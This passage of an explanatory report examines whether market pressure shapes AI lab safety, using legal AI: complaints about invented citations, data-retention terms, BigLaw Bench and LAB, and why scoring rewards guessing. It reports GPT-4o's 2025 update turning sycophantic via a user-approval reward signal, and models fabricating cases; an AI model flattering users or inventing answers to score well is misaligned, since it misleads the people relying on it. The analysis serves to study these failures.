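Whatever the rival does, the lab earns 2 more by rushing. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 4 each instead of the 10 each they could have earned by being careful. If customers notice the rushing and take away business worth 3, rushing earns 9 or 1, and being careful is the better choice in both columns. But if customers can't tell which lab rushed, they take nothing away and the original numbers apply. So what customers can see heavily affects whether they restrain a race or merely reward its winner.

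Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces, which together make a dangerous drug expensive for its maker. They acknowledge that their argument assumes a real advantage to being first. In some markets later entrants do better because they learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. Labs also compete with the same rivals repeatedly, which makes it easier to build trust and to retaliate against a rival that cheats.

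Accuracy can also lose out to speed. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 said that chatbots could show how confident the model is in each answer, but that their makers had no real incentive to add this: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Axios added that labs raise money by promising that AI will replace search engines and workers, and that dwelling on its errors undercuts the pitch. This applies most clearly to chatbots that compete for a mass audience, since a law firm would probably welcome a tool that flagged uncertain answers.

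### Labs as ordinary companies

Some critics think frontier labs should be seen purely as profit-seeking companies. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes half of Anthropic's founding thesis as the belief that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-minded labs must remain at the frontier. The critics reply that staying there costs billions, which only technology giants and large investors can supply, and that these backers expect a return. They argue that a lab that regularly gave up profit for safety would lose its funding to one that didn't, so a lab's internal safety rules last only while they cost it little.

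Critics' main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and the staff, and Altman was back in charge within days. Critics can now add Anthropic, which loosened its core safety policy in February 2026 in response to competition (CP24, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if the company sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

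Proponents of this argument accept that labs will do a good deal of safety work. A reliable model is often the best product, so they expect labs to keep funding technical research that makes models more predictable. But they also expect labs to compromise on safety when being first is worth a great deal, and to resist laws that would constrain them. Much of the pressure they describe comes from investors and suppliers of computing power. Enterprise buyers add to it mainly because their spending persuades investors to put in more.

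In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and calls the contest for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes." Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that contest, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Amodei answers that the race to the bottom is "very real" but that a race to the top can counteract it, mostly through recruits and sometimes through customers. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His most concrete evidence is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which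 Amodei says the company wanted better security and alignment and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is fair evidence against the claim that labs can never act cautiously. It is weak evidence of customers' influence, since Amodei does not say that any of them asked for it. Although he is the best-known defender of the market argument, he evidently does not think the market is enough. In the same essay, he calls for laws that would require audits and limit the speed of AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

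### Everyday errors

Khlaaf's main criticism, made to reporters and republished by the AI Now Institute, is that Anthropic's safety policies have always concentrated on possible future catastrophes and paid too little attention to harm from current AI, including ordinary chatbot errors. This criticism does not fit neatly into either view. The report that carried her comments also noted that people had misused Claude to commit fraud, try to write malware and steal Mexican government data. When Anthropic loosened its policy, Khlaaf said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business.

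Khlaaf's charge of opportunism supports the view that customer pressure makes the largest risks worse. Her complaint about everyday errors fits poorly with the view that customer pressure works, but only on a narrow set of problems. People who hold that second view expect labs to work hard on mistakes that cost buyers money and to neglect catastrophic risks, and Khlaaf describes nearly the reverse. If she is right, customers are failing to get results even on the problem they care about most.

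A lab's safety policy may leave out ordinary errors simply because it exists to cover rare and extreme events. Product teams may still work on those errors all year, so the policy would be weak evidence of how much effort the lab puts into accuracy. Measured error rates are a better test of Khlaaf's claim, and so far they are mixed. Charlotin's count of court cases has been falling, but the Princeton researchers found that early gains in ChatGPT's citations did not last.

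### What evidence would separate the two views

If customer pressure only misses the largest risks, a lab whose enterprise revenue doubles should release models that make fewer of the errors buyers can see, while its work on catastrophic risks stays about the same or changes when laws do. If the pressure makes those risks worse, that work should shrink as more revenue is at stake. Labs would test models for less time when a rival was about to release one, and they would give safety researchers a smaller share of computing power.

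Several developers have adopted common safety measures, but this is weak evidence of a race to the top because they also face the same regulators. A safeguard that spread before any law required it, or that reached labs outside the law's jurisdiction, would be better evidence of market influence. The evidence would be stronger still if buyers had asked for the safeguard and labs without it had lost contracts.

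There is little direct evidence on whether competition for customers reduces AI developers' work on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Based on other industries, it argued that competition tends to discourage such spending when a product, like an AI model, is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer. The 2026 edition found limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work over the long term. Anyone can compare release dates, but the labs keep internal records of how many hours they spend on testing and how much computing power they give to safety research. Evaluators embedded in the labs could collect those figures and publish them if their agreements allow it.

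## Does a law firm's complaint reach the people who train the model?

Suppose an associate at a large law firm asks a legal AI product for authority on a point of contract law, and the resulting memo cites a case that does not exist. A partner catches the mistake before the memo leaves the firm. If somebody complains, two very different fixes are possible.

The quicker repair is to change the product around the model. An engineer can rewrite the standing instructions that the software sends with each question, connect a better case database, add a program that looks up every citation, or switch to another lab's model. Changing the model itself takes longer, and only the lab can do it for a closed model such as Claude or GPT. In post-training, the stage after pretraining, the lab's staff show the model good answers to imitate, then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the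 model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A complaint affects post-training only if someone turns the complaint into an example or a score.

Many complaints probably never leave the firm, because lawyers who correct a model's error in review don't usually report it to the developer. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Harvey's Gabe Pereyra on the Future of Legal AI*, Harvey's president and co-founder compared hallucinations to associates' mistakes. Pereyra said firms catch both by checking work before it reaches the client, and that hallucinations hadn't really stopped firms from using the product over the previous year.

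### The vendor's support desk

A firm that does complain will normally go to the vendor first. In a 2026 talk, Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Pereyra said that once a model is in use, Harvey tracks how much lawyers use it, whether it stays online, how many tokens it consumes, and product feedback, which he described as "angry customer emails." Harvey uses these signals to help decide whether to keep the model, so an email about a case the model invented could lose the lab some business.

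The email will rarely include enough detail to explain the error. Pereyra said Harvey can't train on its customers' data or even look at it. An engineer may learn that a case was fictitious without seeing the question, the client's documents or the passages that the search returned. Without those, the engineer can't easily tell whether the search missed the right case or the model didn't use it.

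Harvey also limits what the labs can see. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) lists three conditions Harvey sets for every lab: zero data retention, no access to customers' data by lab staff, and no training on what customers type. Working with several labs gives Harvey, a large customer, the leverage to enforce these conditions. It is using that leverage to keep client files away from the labs, even though those files contain the evidence of most errors.

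Harvey gets around this by rebuilding the work with fictional clients. One of its lawyers first lists problems to plant in a company's records, such as a missing contract or two contracts that conflict. AI generates the documents around those problems, and outside firms help make them realistic. A model then writes a memo on the records, and a grader checks which planted problems the model found. Harvey could treat the invented citation similarly, by writing a matter in which no case supports the client's point and rewarding a model for reporting that none does.

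Pereyra told the Sequoia audience that Harvey shares data with the labs to help them improve their models. This is unusually direct testimony that lawyers' experience feeds into training, but he did not say which data the labs had used or which models had improved. He also called the gap between synthetic tasks and real use his biggest open question about data. A model that handles a fictional acquisition well may do worse when a lawyer asks it to draft an email, and Harvey cannot check its customers' emails to find out.

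Vendors can now also train models themselves. Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, using synthetic, public and expert-written data but no customer data. In a related project, it trained another open model to extract information from large sets of documents. After training, that model's citation quality was 12.1 points higher than that of the strongest alternative Harvey tested. It learned to abstain when a question did not apply to a document, and to cite the exact evidence without padding. Training can evidently reduce errors similar to the one in the associate's memo. But the improvement is in Harvey's own model, and a vendor that can fix a fault itself has less need to persuade a lab to fix it.

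### Account managers and visiting engineers

A firm that buys directly from a lab can complain to the lab's own staff. Mark Pike, the Anthropic lawyer who leads its legal product, says in Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World* that the company's Applied AI team helps legal customers install and adopt Claude. An account manager can pass on a description of the problem, but an engineer working alongside the firm's lawyers can, with the firm's permission, rerun the question and look at what the search returned.

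But that engineer's job is to get the customer's system working. The obvious remedy for the memo is a better instruction or database, and once that works, nobody at the firm has much reason to ask whether the model has changed. Pike used to tell customers not to use an earlier legal plug-in "out of the box" and to add their own playbooks. The advice is sensible, but it leaves each firm to correct the model's tendencies on its own.

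Pike relayed praise when asked what feedback legal customers were giving: a partner at Quinn Emanuel had built a litigation platform on Claude, Harvey had reported Claude's best score yet on its benchmark, and the vendor Eve preferred Claude for faithful citations. A product lead is unlikely to list complaints on launch day, so the interview is poor evidence of how Anthropic handles them.

Harvey gave OpenAI a more useful criticism in 2024. In *Harvey is building legal agents and workflows with OpenAI o1*, its founders, Pereyra and Weinberg (2024), praised OpenAI's new reasoning model but said it was best at problems with definite answers, such as coding and mathematics. They thought a general model could reason too narrowly about legal problems, which often have several defensible answers and depend on context. Harvey's lawyers and researchers were working with OpenAI to find and create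 data that would help. The criticism had clearly reached people who could train a model, but the founders did not report what OpenAI did with it in later releases.

### The model OpenAI trained for Harvey

OpenAI and Harvey had already produced the best-documented case of lawyers changing a model. According to OpenAI's customer story *Harvey*, Harvey wanted a system that would answer a client's question thoroughly from case law and cite every source. Its engineers tried retrieval. They also used OpenAI's public service for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's examples. Winston Weinberg, Harvey's chief executive, said retrieval could answer simple questions but was much weaker at finding support for an argument.

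Harvey's lawyers then explained to OpenAI's researchers how case-law research works, and the researchers explained what they could change in the model. They started with cases from Delaware, then expanded to the rest of the United States, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. Lawyers at 10 of the largest law firms compared the custom model's answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. OpenAI also reported an 83% increase in factual responses. Weinberg said the model did not make up cases, and that the case cited for each sentence supported it.

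Those figures come from a page that promotes OpenAI's services, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4's responses were factual to begin with. If 50 in every 100 were factual, an 83% increase would bring the total to about 92. If 40 were, the total would be about 73, leaving more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Weinberg also said that lawyers usually preferred the custom model's answers because they were longer and more complete. That helps in legal research, but a long answer can still contain a false citation.

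Even so, lawyers did describe a failure to the people who train models, and those people trained a better one. The benefit was narrow because OpenAI promises business customers that it will not share their custom models with anyone else. A lawyer using ordinary GPT-4 would have had no protection from the errors that Harvey's model had been trained to avoid.

In May 2025, Harvey announced that it was adding general models from Anthropic and Google to those from OpenAI (Harvey, 2025). In less than a year, seven general models, three of them from labs other than OpenAI, had scored higher than the system Harvey first tested on its own benchmark. Because the models had different strengths, Harvey wanted to choose one for each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was excellent at drafting but struggled with trial preparation, partly because it reasoned poorly about hearsay. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw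 Bench* (2026) puts the improvement in general models' scores since 2024 at roughly 60% to 90%. Pereyra later recalled that the next general model would quickly match whatever Harvey had gained from post-training.

Lawyers' feedback may have contributed to that improvement, since Harvey was sharing data with labs. But models from several labs improved at about the same time, including models that Harvey had not yet adopted, so general progress in training probably caused most of it. A firm that complained about an invented citation in 2024 may well have seen fewer by 2026 even if no one at a lab had read its complaint.

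### Freshfields, early access and Claude for Legal

Early access lets a law firm complain before a model's release, while the lab can still adjust the model's post-training or hold the model back. The lab gets feedback from an expert user, but only on the tasks the firm happens to try. By then, the lab has also finished pretraining and may have a launch date.

Freshfields gained access to Anthropic's future models and tools under a multi-year agreement announced in April (Freshfields, 2026). The firm had given 5,700 staff access to Claude through its own platform, and usage had risen about 500% in six weeks. Its lawyers will work with Anthropic's product teams to build legal applications, including agents for research, contract review and due diligence.

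Freshfields and Anthropic did not promise in their announcement that lawyers' corrections would affect how Anthropic trains Claude, and they set no target for errors. Global Legal Post's *Freshfields seeks to 'co-innovate at pace' with Anthropic partnership* adds that they did not reveal the deal's terms and might sell the resulting tools to other law firms. Usage figures show that lawyers opened the program often, but not how often it was wrong or what anyone did about the errors.

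Under one part of the agreement, Freshfields and Anthropic's in-house lawyers plan to spend 12 months designing new ways of delivering legal services to Anthropic itself. Because Anthropic would be the client, its lawyers could see an error such as an invented case in a memo and decide for themselves whether to show the file to the company's researchers. Errors in this work could therefore reach the researchers more directly than errors in work for the firm's other clients.

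Claude for Legal followed on 12 May, with 12 plug-ins for particular kinds of legal work and more than 20 connectors to other legal software. *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that weeks before the launch, opposing lawyers had found a hallucination in a bankruptcy filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm. Anthropic addresses such errors with "grounding", its name for retrieving material from Westlaw, from the court archive CourtListener or from a firm's own files.

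The connectors respond to lawyers' best-known complaint, and they may prevent many invented cases. But they fix the product around the model rather than the model itself. They don't help a lawyer who uses Claude without them, and a model can still misread a real case that a connector supplies. Legal IT Insider's *Claude for Legal* describes large firms as becoming co-development partners rather than passive customers. That fairly describes the workflows the firms are building, but it is much less certain that they are helping to develop Claude.

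Freshfields has a similar relationship with Google. More than 5,000 of its employees use tools built with Google's technology for due diligence, case management and contract review, and some staff use Gemini, Google's model, to transcribe meetings and summarise documents. The firm's executives told Global Legal Post they saw significant benefits but could not estimate an overall return. As with the Anthropic agreement, the public account does not mention any change Google made to a model because of the firm's lawyers.

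### What the labs agree not to see

Developers can often learn directly from conversations with consumer chatbots, but business contracts normally prevent this. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on what customers submit or receive, but allow it to use any feedback they choose to give. The terms also make customers responsible for checking factual statements.

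The associate could give that feedback by clicking the thumbs-down button in Anthropic's own apps. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company then stores the entire conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user and the customer, and may train on it. This is the most direct way for a bad memo to reach the training data. However, an administrator can turn off the button for the whole organisation, and the American Bar Association's guidance on client consent gives a law firm good reason to do so.

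A report sent this way may also lack the most useful evidence, because it excludes raw material from connectors unless someone has copied that material into the conversation. If Claude misread a judgment it fetched through a connector, Anthropic's researchers could receive the wrong answer without the judgment.

OpenAI and Google offer broadly similar terms:

- OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs by default. A customer can choose to share feedback, test data or its use of the API with OpenAI, which may then use them to evaluate and train future models.
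- Google promises cloud customers that it will not train its own models on their data without permission. A version of Google's cloud agreement for US government buyers lets the company use customers' suggestions without restriction.

Anthropic also has a broader opt-in. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can join a Development Partner Program and let Anthropic train on everything the customer submits. A software firm might accept that for some of its code, but it is hard to imagine a law firm accepting it for its work on a client's merger.

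Access through a cloud platform adds another barrier, because Anthropic generally cannot see what customers type into Claude on Amazon's or Google's platform. Under its 2024 terms for Google's platform, Anthropic received figures on the volume of use but none of the content (Anthropic, 2024). A fall in volume might mean that a firm has lost confidence in Claude after finding an invented case, or that a large lawsuit has settled.

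Lawyers are still more cautious because of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure. Sharing those communications with outsiders can put that protection at risk. Pereyra described the resulting stand-off, in which Harvey told law firms it could train a model on their client data, and they asked for proof that this worked but refused to share the data Harvey needed to produce it. Synthetic records have since let Harvey demonstrate the method, and some firms now want to try it on their own files.

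Even a firm that lets its feedback improve a model may not want other firms to benefit. When Allen & Overy adopted Harvey in 2023, Pereyra told LawSites that feedback from the firm's lawyers would improve only the firm's own version of the model, which was kept separate from other firms' versions. He presented this as an advantage because a firm's working methods help distinguish it from competitors. The arrangement protects confidentiality, but each firm has to find and correct the same mistakes itself.

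### A complaint that did change something

Enterprise buyers won a clear concession from Anthropic in 2026 over the 30-day retention rule it had introduced with Fable 5 in June. Anthropic wanted the rule because some attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, a pattern it would miss if it checked each exchange separately and then deleted it. AWS blocked access to the new models unless customers agreed to share data with the model provider.

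Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses found this hard to accept. On 19 August, OpenAI announced an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems would look for misuse across a customer's sessions and send OpenAI only a limited warning, and OpenAI's staff would see none of the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's policy.

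About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a redesign of its own. More than 100 companies helped shape it, including law firms and most of the largest American banks, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The redesign lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and sends automated warnings to their staff, so Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to pushback from enterprises. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule was still the default in late November, with eligible customers exempt until the new system is ready.

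The episode shows that complaints can reach people with authority at a lab, but these customers had advantages that the associate lacks. They all objected to the same rule, they could not use an expensive product until Anthropic changed it, and a rival was offering what they wanted. An invented citation affects one matter at one firm, which will usually correct the memo and keep paying.

Their success did not make Claude more accurate, and Anthropic says the new controls do not change the model's behaviour. If anything, Anthropic will see less of what goes wrong. The loss for accuracy is probably small, because Anthropic says it collected the logs to detect misuse and will never train on enterprise data without explicit permission. That commitment contradicts Ben Thompson's suspicion that the company would eventually train on the logs.

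### What a thumbs-up rewards

More feedback would not necessarily make models more accurate. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail.

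During post-training, OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose one answer corrects the user and scores 8 out of 10 for quality but 3 for approval, while another agrees with the user and scores 5 for quality but 9 for approval. If quality counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the correction scores higher, 7.0 to 5.8. If approval's share rises to 40%, the agreeable answer has the higher total, 6.6 to 6.0. Training would then make agreement more likely, although nobody at the lab had decided to reward flattery.

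Lawyers could make the same mistake when rating legal research. An invented case that fits the argument looks like a good result until someone searches for it, while a busy associate may give a thumbs-down to an honest but disappointing report that no authority exists. It would be much safer to collect ratings after a citation check than when the answer appears. The 97% preference for Harvey's custom model deserves a similar but milder doubt, because the lawyers liked longer answers so much.

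OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, and neither caught the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' ratings. It later concluded that it should have paid the testers more attention. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An early-access partner such as Freshfields could end up in the same position as the testers, raising a well-founded objection that a lab weighs against encouraging numbers.

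Complaints from the public did have a rapid effect. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night its engineers changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day and didn't require training a new model.

OpenAI also promised to let problems such as hallucination and unreliability block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. Law firms could benefit from this promise, but OpenAI made it in response to a failure in a consumer chatbot.

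### What would count as proof

To show that a law firm's complaint changed training, a lab would need to trace it to a particular training example or scoring rule, and then to the model trained with it. Testers could give the old and new models fresh questions of the same kind, with identical instructions and no search tool, to rule out a better database as the cause of any improvement.

Anyone measuring a complaint's effect would also have to allow for general progress. If invented citations fell from 20% of answers to 8% at the lab that received the complaint, and from 20% to 10% at a similar lab that did not, ten of the 12 percentage points would probably have come without the complaint. The complaint might explain the other two or so. Seven models overtook Harvey's original system within a year, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit complaints with far too much of the improvement.

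OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update includes several parts of such a record: the dates, the signal OpenAI added, the warnings it received and the reasons for its decision. A lab could publish as much about a legal error without exposing a client by using a fictional matter that reproduces the error. Harvey could readily help, because it already writes fictional matters, shares data with the labs and tests new models. It would need to disclose which examples it gave to which lab, and when.

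## Do buyers' tests of accuracy change what developers train for?

A benchmark is much more useful to a lab than a complaint about one court case that a model made up. Lawyers could make a benchmark by collecting 200 questions that models have answered badly and writing down what a correct answer to each must contain. A lab can then test two versions of a model on it overnight and keep the better one. Its researchers can use the same marking scheme as a reward in post-training, and its marketing staff can put a good score in the launch announcement, where buyers and rivals will see it.

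The lab can do all this without seeing a client's file, but it is then training the model to satisfy a marking scheme that may not match what lawyers need.

### BigLaw Bench

Harvey published its own legal benchmark, BigLaw Bench, in 2024. The tasks are short pieces of law-firm work, such as answering a question about a contract or comparing cases. Experts write criteria for each task, and a model's score depends on how well its answers meet them.

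In one task, the model must apply the US rules on hearsay (roughly, evidence of what someone said outside court) to separate statements that are not hearsay from hearsay that a court would admit anyway. Early models mixed up the two groups or reversed them. Harvey took this as a warning that a model might have learned other rules of evidence and procedure just as badly. Harvey says the benchmark helps it work with labs on models' legal ability, and that most models now sort the statements correctly, especially when they can search the web.

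Harvey has also used the benchmark to look for sycophancy, which means giving users the answers they want to hear. For one question, it asked how likely certain actions were to trigger a clause that promises an investor terms as good as other investors get. Harvey asked this neutrally, then as a fund manager looking for a loophole, then as the investor hoping to benefit. The right prediction is the same each time, so a change in a model's prediction showed sycophancy.

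The scores are useful advertising. In May 2025, Google promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro on its developer site with an article about Harvey's tests. Harvey often announces a score when it adds a new model to its product. Harvey (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% in February 2026, the best result for any Claude model up to then. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% in April, up from 91.0% for GPT-5.4. In July, Harvey (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 92.7%.

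With scores this high, a new model has little room to stand out. In the same July announcement, Harvey reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.5% of the tasks on a newer, much stricter test.

### A test with no partial credit

That test is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), described in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). It has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Each gives an AI agent a folder of documents and a short instruction, like a partner's request to an associate. In one task, the agent reviews a fictional software company's contracts and reports which ones a planned takeover would affect. The designers planted nine legal problems in the files and wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria. The agent gets credit only if it meets all 57, because a report that finds eight of ten risks may miss the one that changes the price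 of the deal.

In *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), by the AI testing company Vals AI, the leading model on 19 November was Gemini 4 Argon, which met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks.

LAB has about 60 criteria per task. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all of them on about 10% of tasks (0.963^60). The real figure is higher because failures cluster in the harder tasks. At 99% per criterion, the same calculation gives 55%. A developer that trains toward this score therefore gains a lot from removing the last few errors, though doing so would barely change its score on BigLaw Bench. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) similarly argues that legal AI has limited use on its own until it crosses a hard-to-define threshold of dependability, and then becomes far more valuable.

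All-pass grading also magnifies the effect of faults in the test. Vals AI notes that Harvey had to remove 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set of 120 tasks used for ranking models. If each was in a different task, no model could have completed more than 103 tasks before the criteria were removed.

Harvey wants labs to use LAB for training as well as testing. Grupen and colleagues write that its criteria can be "fed back into agent training loops as per-criterion reward signals." They thank research groups at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for contributions but don't describe what each contributed. LawNext (2026) reports that Harvey has published the code and some of the tasks on GitHub. The labs clearly know about the test and could train on part of it, but this doesn't show that they have.

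### From one false claim to a false memo

Harvey's *BigLaw Bench — Hallucinations* (2024) defines a hallucination as a factual claim that a source of truth can disprove. Harvey measured errors of understanding and reasoning separately. AI models split each answer into claims and checked them against the documents supplied with the task, and people then reviewed the results. About one in 500 claims made by Harvey's own assistant was false, compared with about one in 150 for Claude and about one in 75 for Gemini.

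A lawyer usually needs the whole memo to be right. Suppose a memo makes 50 claims, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of being false. The chance that all of them are true is (499/500)^50, or about 90%, which leaves about a 10% chance of at least one false claim. That rises to about 28% if the error rate per claim is 1 in 150, and about 49% if it is 1 in 75.

Errors probably cluster in difficult memos, which would lower these chances but put more errors in each memo that has any. Harvey calculated its rates by counting sentences that contained a false claim, so the calculations strictly apply to a memo of 50 sentences. The rates are also out of date, because labs have replaced all the models in the test.

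### Two tests from outside

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had promised would avoid hallucinations. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick only the questions the products answered worst. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

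An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. A person marked every answer by hand. A second marker, who had not seen the first marks, checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the first marker on 85.4% of them.

| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 33% | 25% |
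| Ask Practical Law AI | about 19% | 17% | 62% |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that GPT-4, working without a search tool, hallucinated on 43% of the questions in one study. In an earlier study it also covers, the rates were 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2. The newer models did better in that earlier study, but the two GPT-4 figures come from different questions, so they do not show a trend.

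LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations." When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case with a working link. The claim about citations was true only in the sense that the link led to a real document.

Who could fix the errors depends on what caused them. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, and a better model from a lab might have prevented many of those. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and LexisNexis could work on its own search software without a lab's help.

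The journal published the study in 2025, but the researchers tested the products between March and May 2024. In 2026, the UNC Law Library cited a range of 17% to 33% as 2025 research. That range matches the study's results and describes products that are now more than two years old.

The Stanford figures look far worse than Harvey's partly because they count errors per answer rather than per claim. If an answer makes ten independent claims and 17% of answers contain an error, the error rate per claim is about 1.8%, which is still about nine times the rate Harvey reported for its assistant. The rest of the gap could easily come from the tasks, because Harvey supplied the relevant documents, while the products in the Stanford test had to find them. Harvey also excluded reasoning errors. A buyer who compares the two headline numbers will learn very little about which product is better.

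Vals AI worked with law firms to produce its legal reports, which compared AI products with practising lawyers. The first, from February 2025, covered tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow, according to LawNext (2025). The lawyers scored highest at marking up contracts and researching company filings, and AI products scored highest in the other categories.

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, came out in October 2025 and used 200 questions about US law. Accuracy made up half of the score, and markers also considered whether legal authorities supported the answer. The report compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers. Counsel Stack came first, but the AI products' average scores were within four points of each other, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s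 benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

ChatGPT's strong result suggests that general models had nearly caught up with specialist products, at least on questions like these. Similarly, general models soon overtook Harvey's custom-trained model on the company's own benchmark.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that many accuracy tests encourage models to make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They start with pretraining. Suppose someone mixes true statements with random false ones and treats a model as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the model often misjudges which statements are true, it will also generate false ones. More exactly:

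error rate ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

Here e is the share of statements the model misjudges, |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are. The two subtracted terms are often small, because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than right and pretraining tends to keep δ low.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, a newly pretrained model should invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Much the same is probably true of obscure procedural rules that appear once in the data.

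Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think benchmarks discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know." A guess with a 30% chance of being right then averages 0.3 points, which is better than admitting uncertainty. If each error instead loses three points, the same guess averages −1.8 points (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3), and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

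Suppose two models take a 100-question test on case law, and both answer 70 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets nine right. Ordinary scoring ranks the second model higher, 79 to 70, even though it gave 21 wrong answers. If the test deducts three points for each wrong answer, the second model's score falls to 16, while the first model's stays at 70.

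Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because far more tests will still reward guessing. They want to change how the dominant benchmarks are scored.

A lab can, however, penalise errors in its own training and accept a slightly lower public score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several post-training methods have already reduced hallucinations. Whether a lab will accept a lower leaderboard rank probably depends partly on what its customers notice. Jay Madheswaran, who runs the legal AI vendor Eve, told Fortune (2026) that in litigation a convincing hallucination "is worse than no answer." Eve tests every model with more than 24 of its own scorers. If enough vendors did this and deducted marks for wrong answers, labs would have a commercial reason to train models to answer "I don't know" when they are uncertain.

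Failing to answer also makes a tool less useful. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the Stanford questions, and a lawyer might well prefer a tool that makes more mistakes but helps more often. The right penalty for errors depends on how much harm they do and how quickly someone can catch them.

### Lawyers change a scoring rule

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited general benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and reports that in late 2025 all of them still gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

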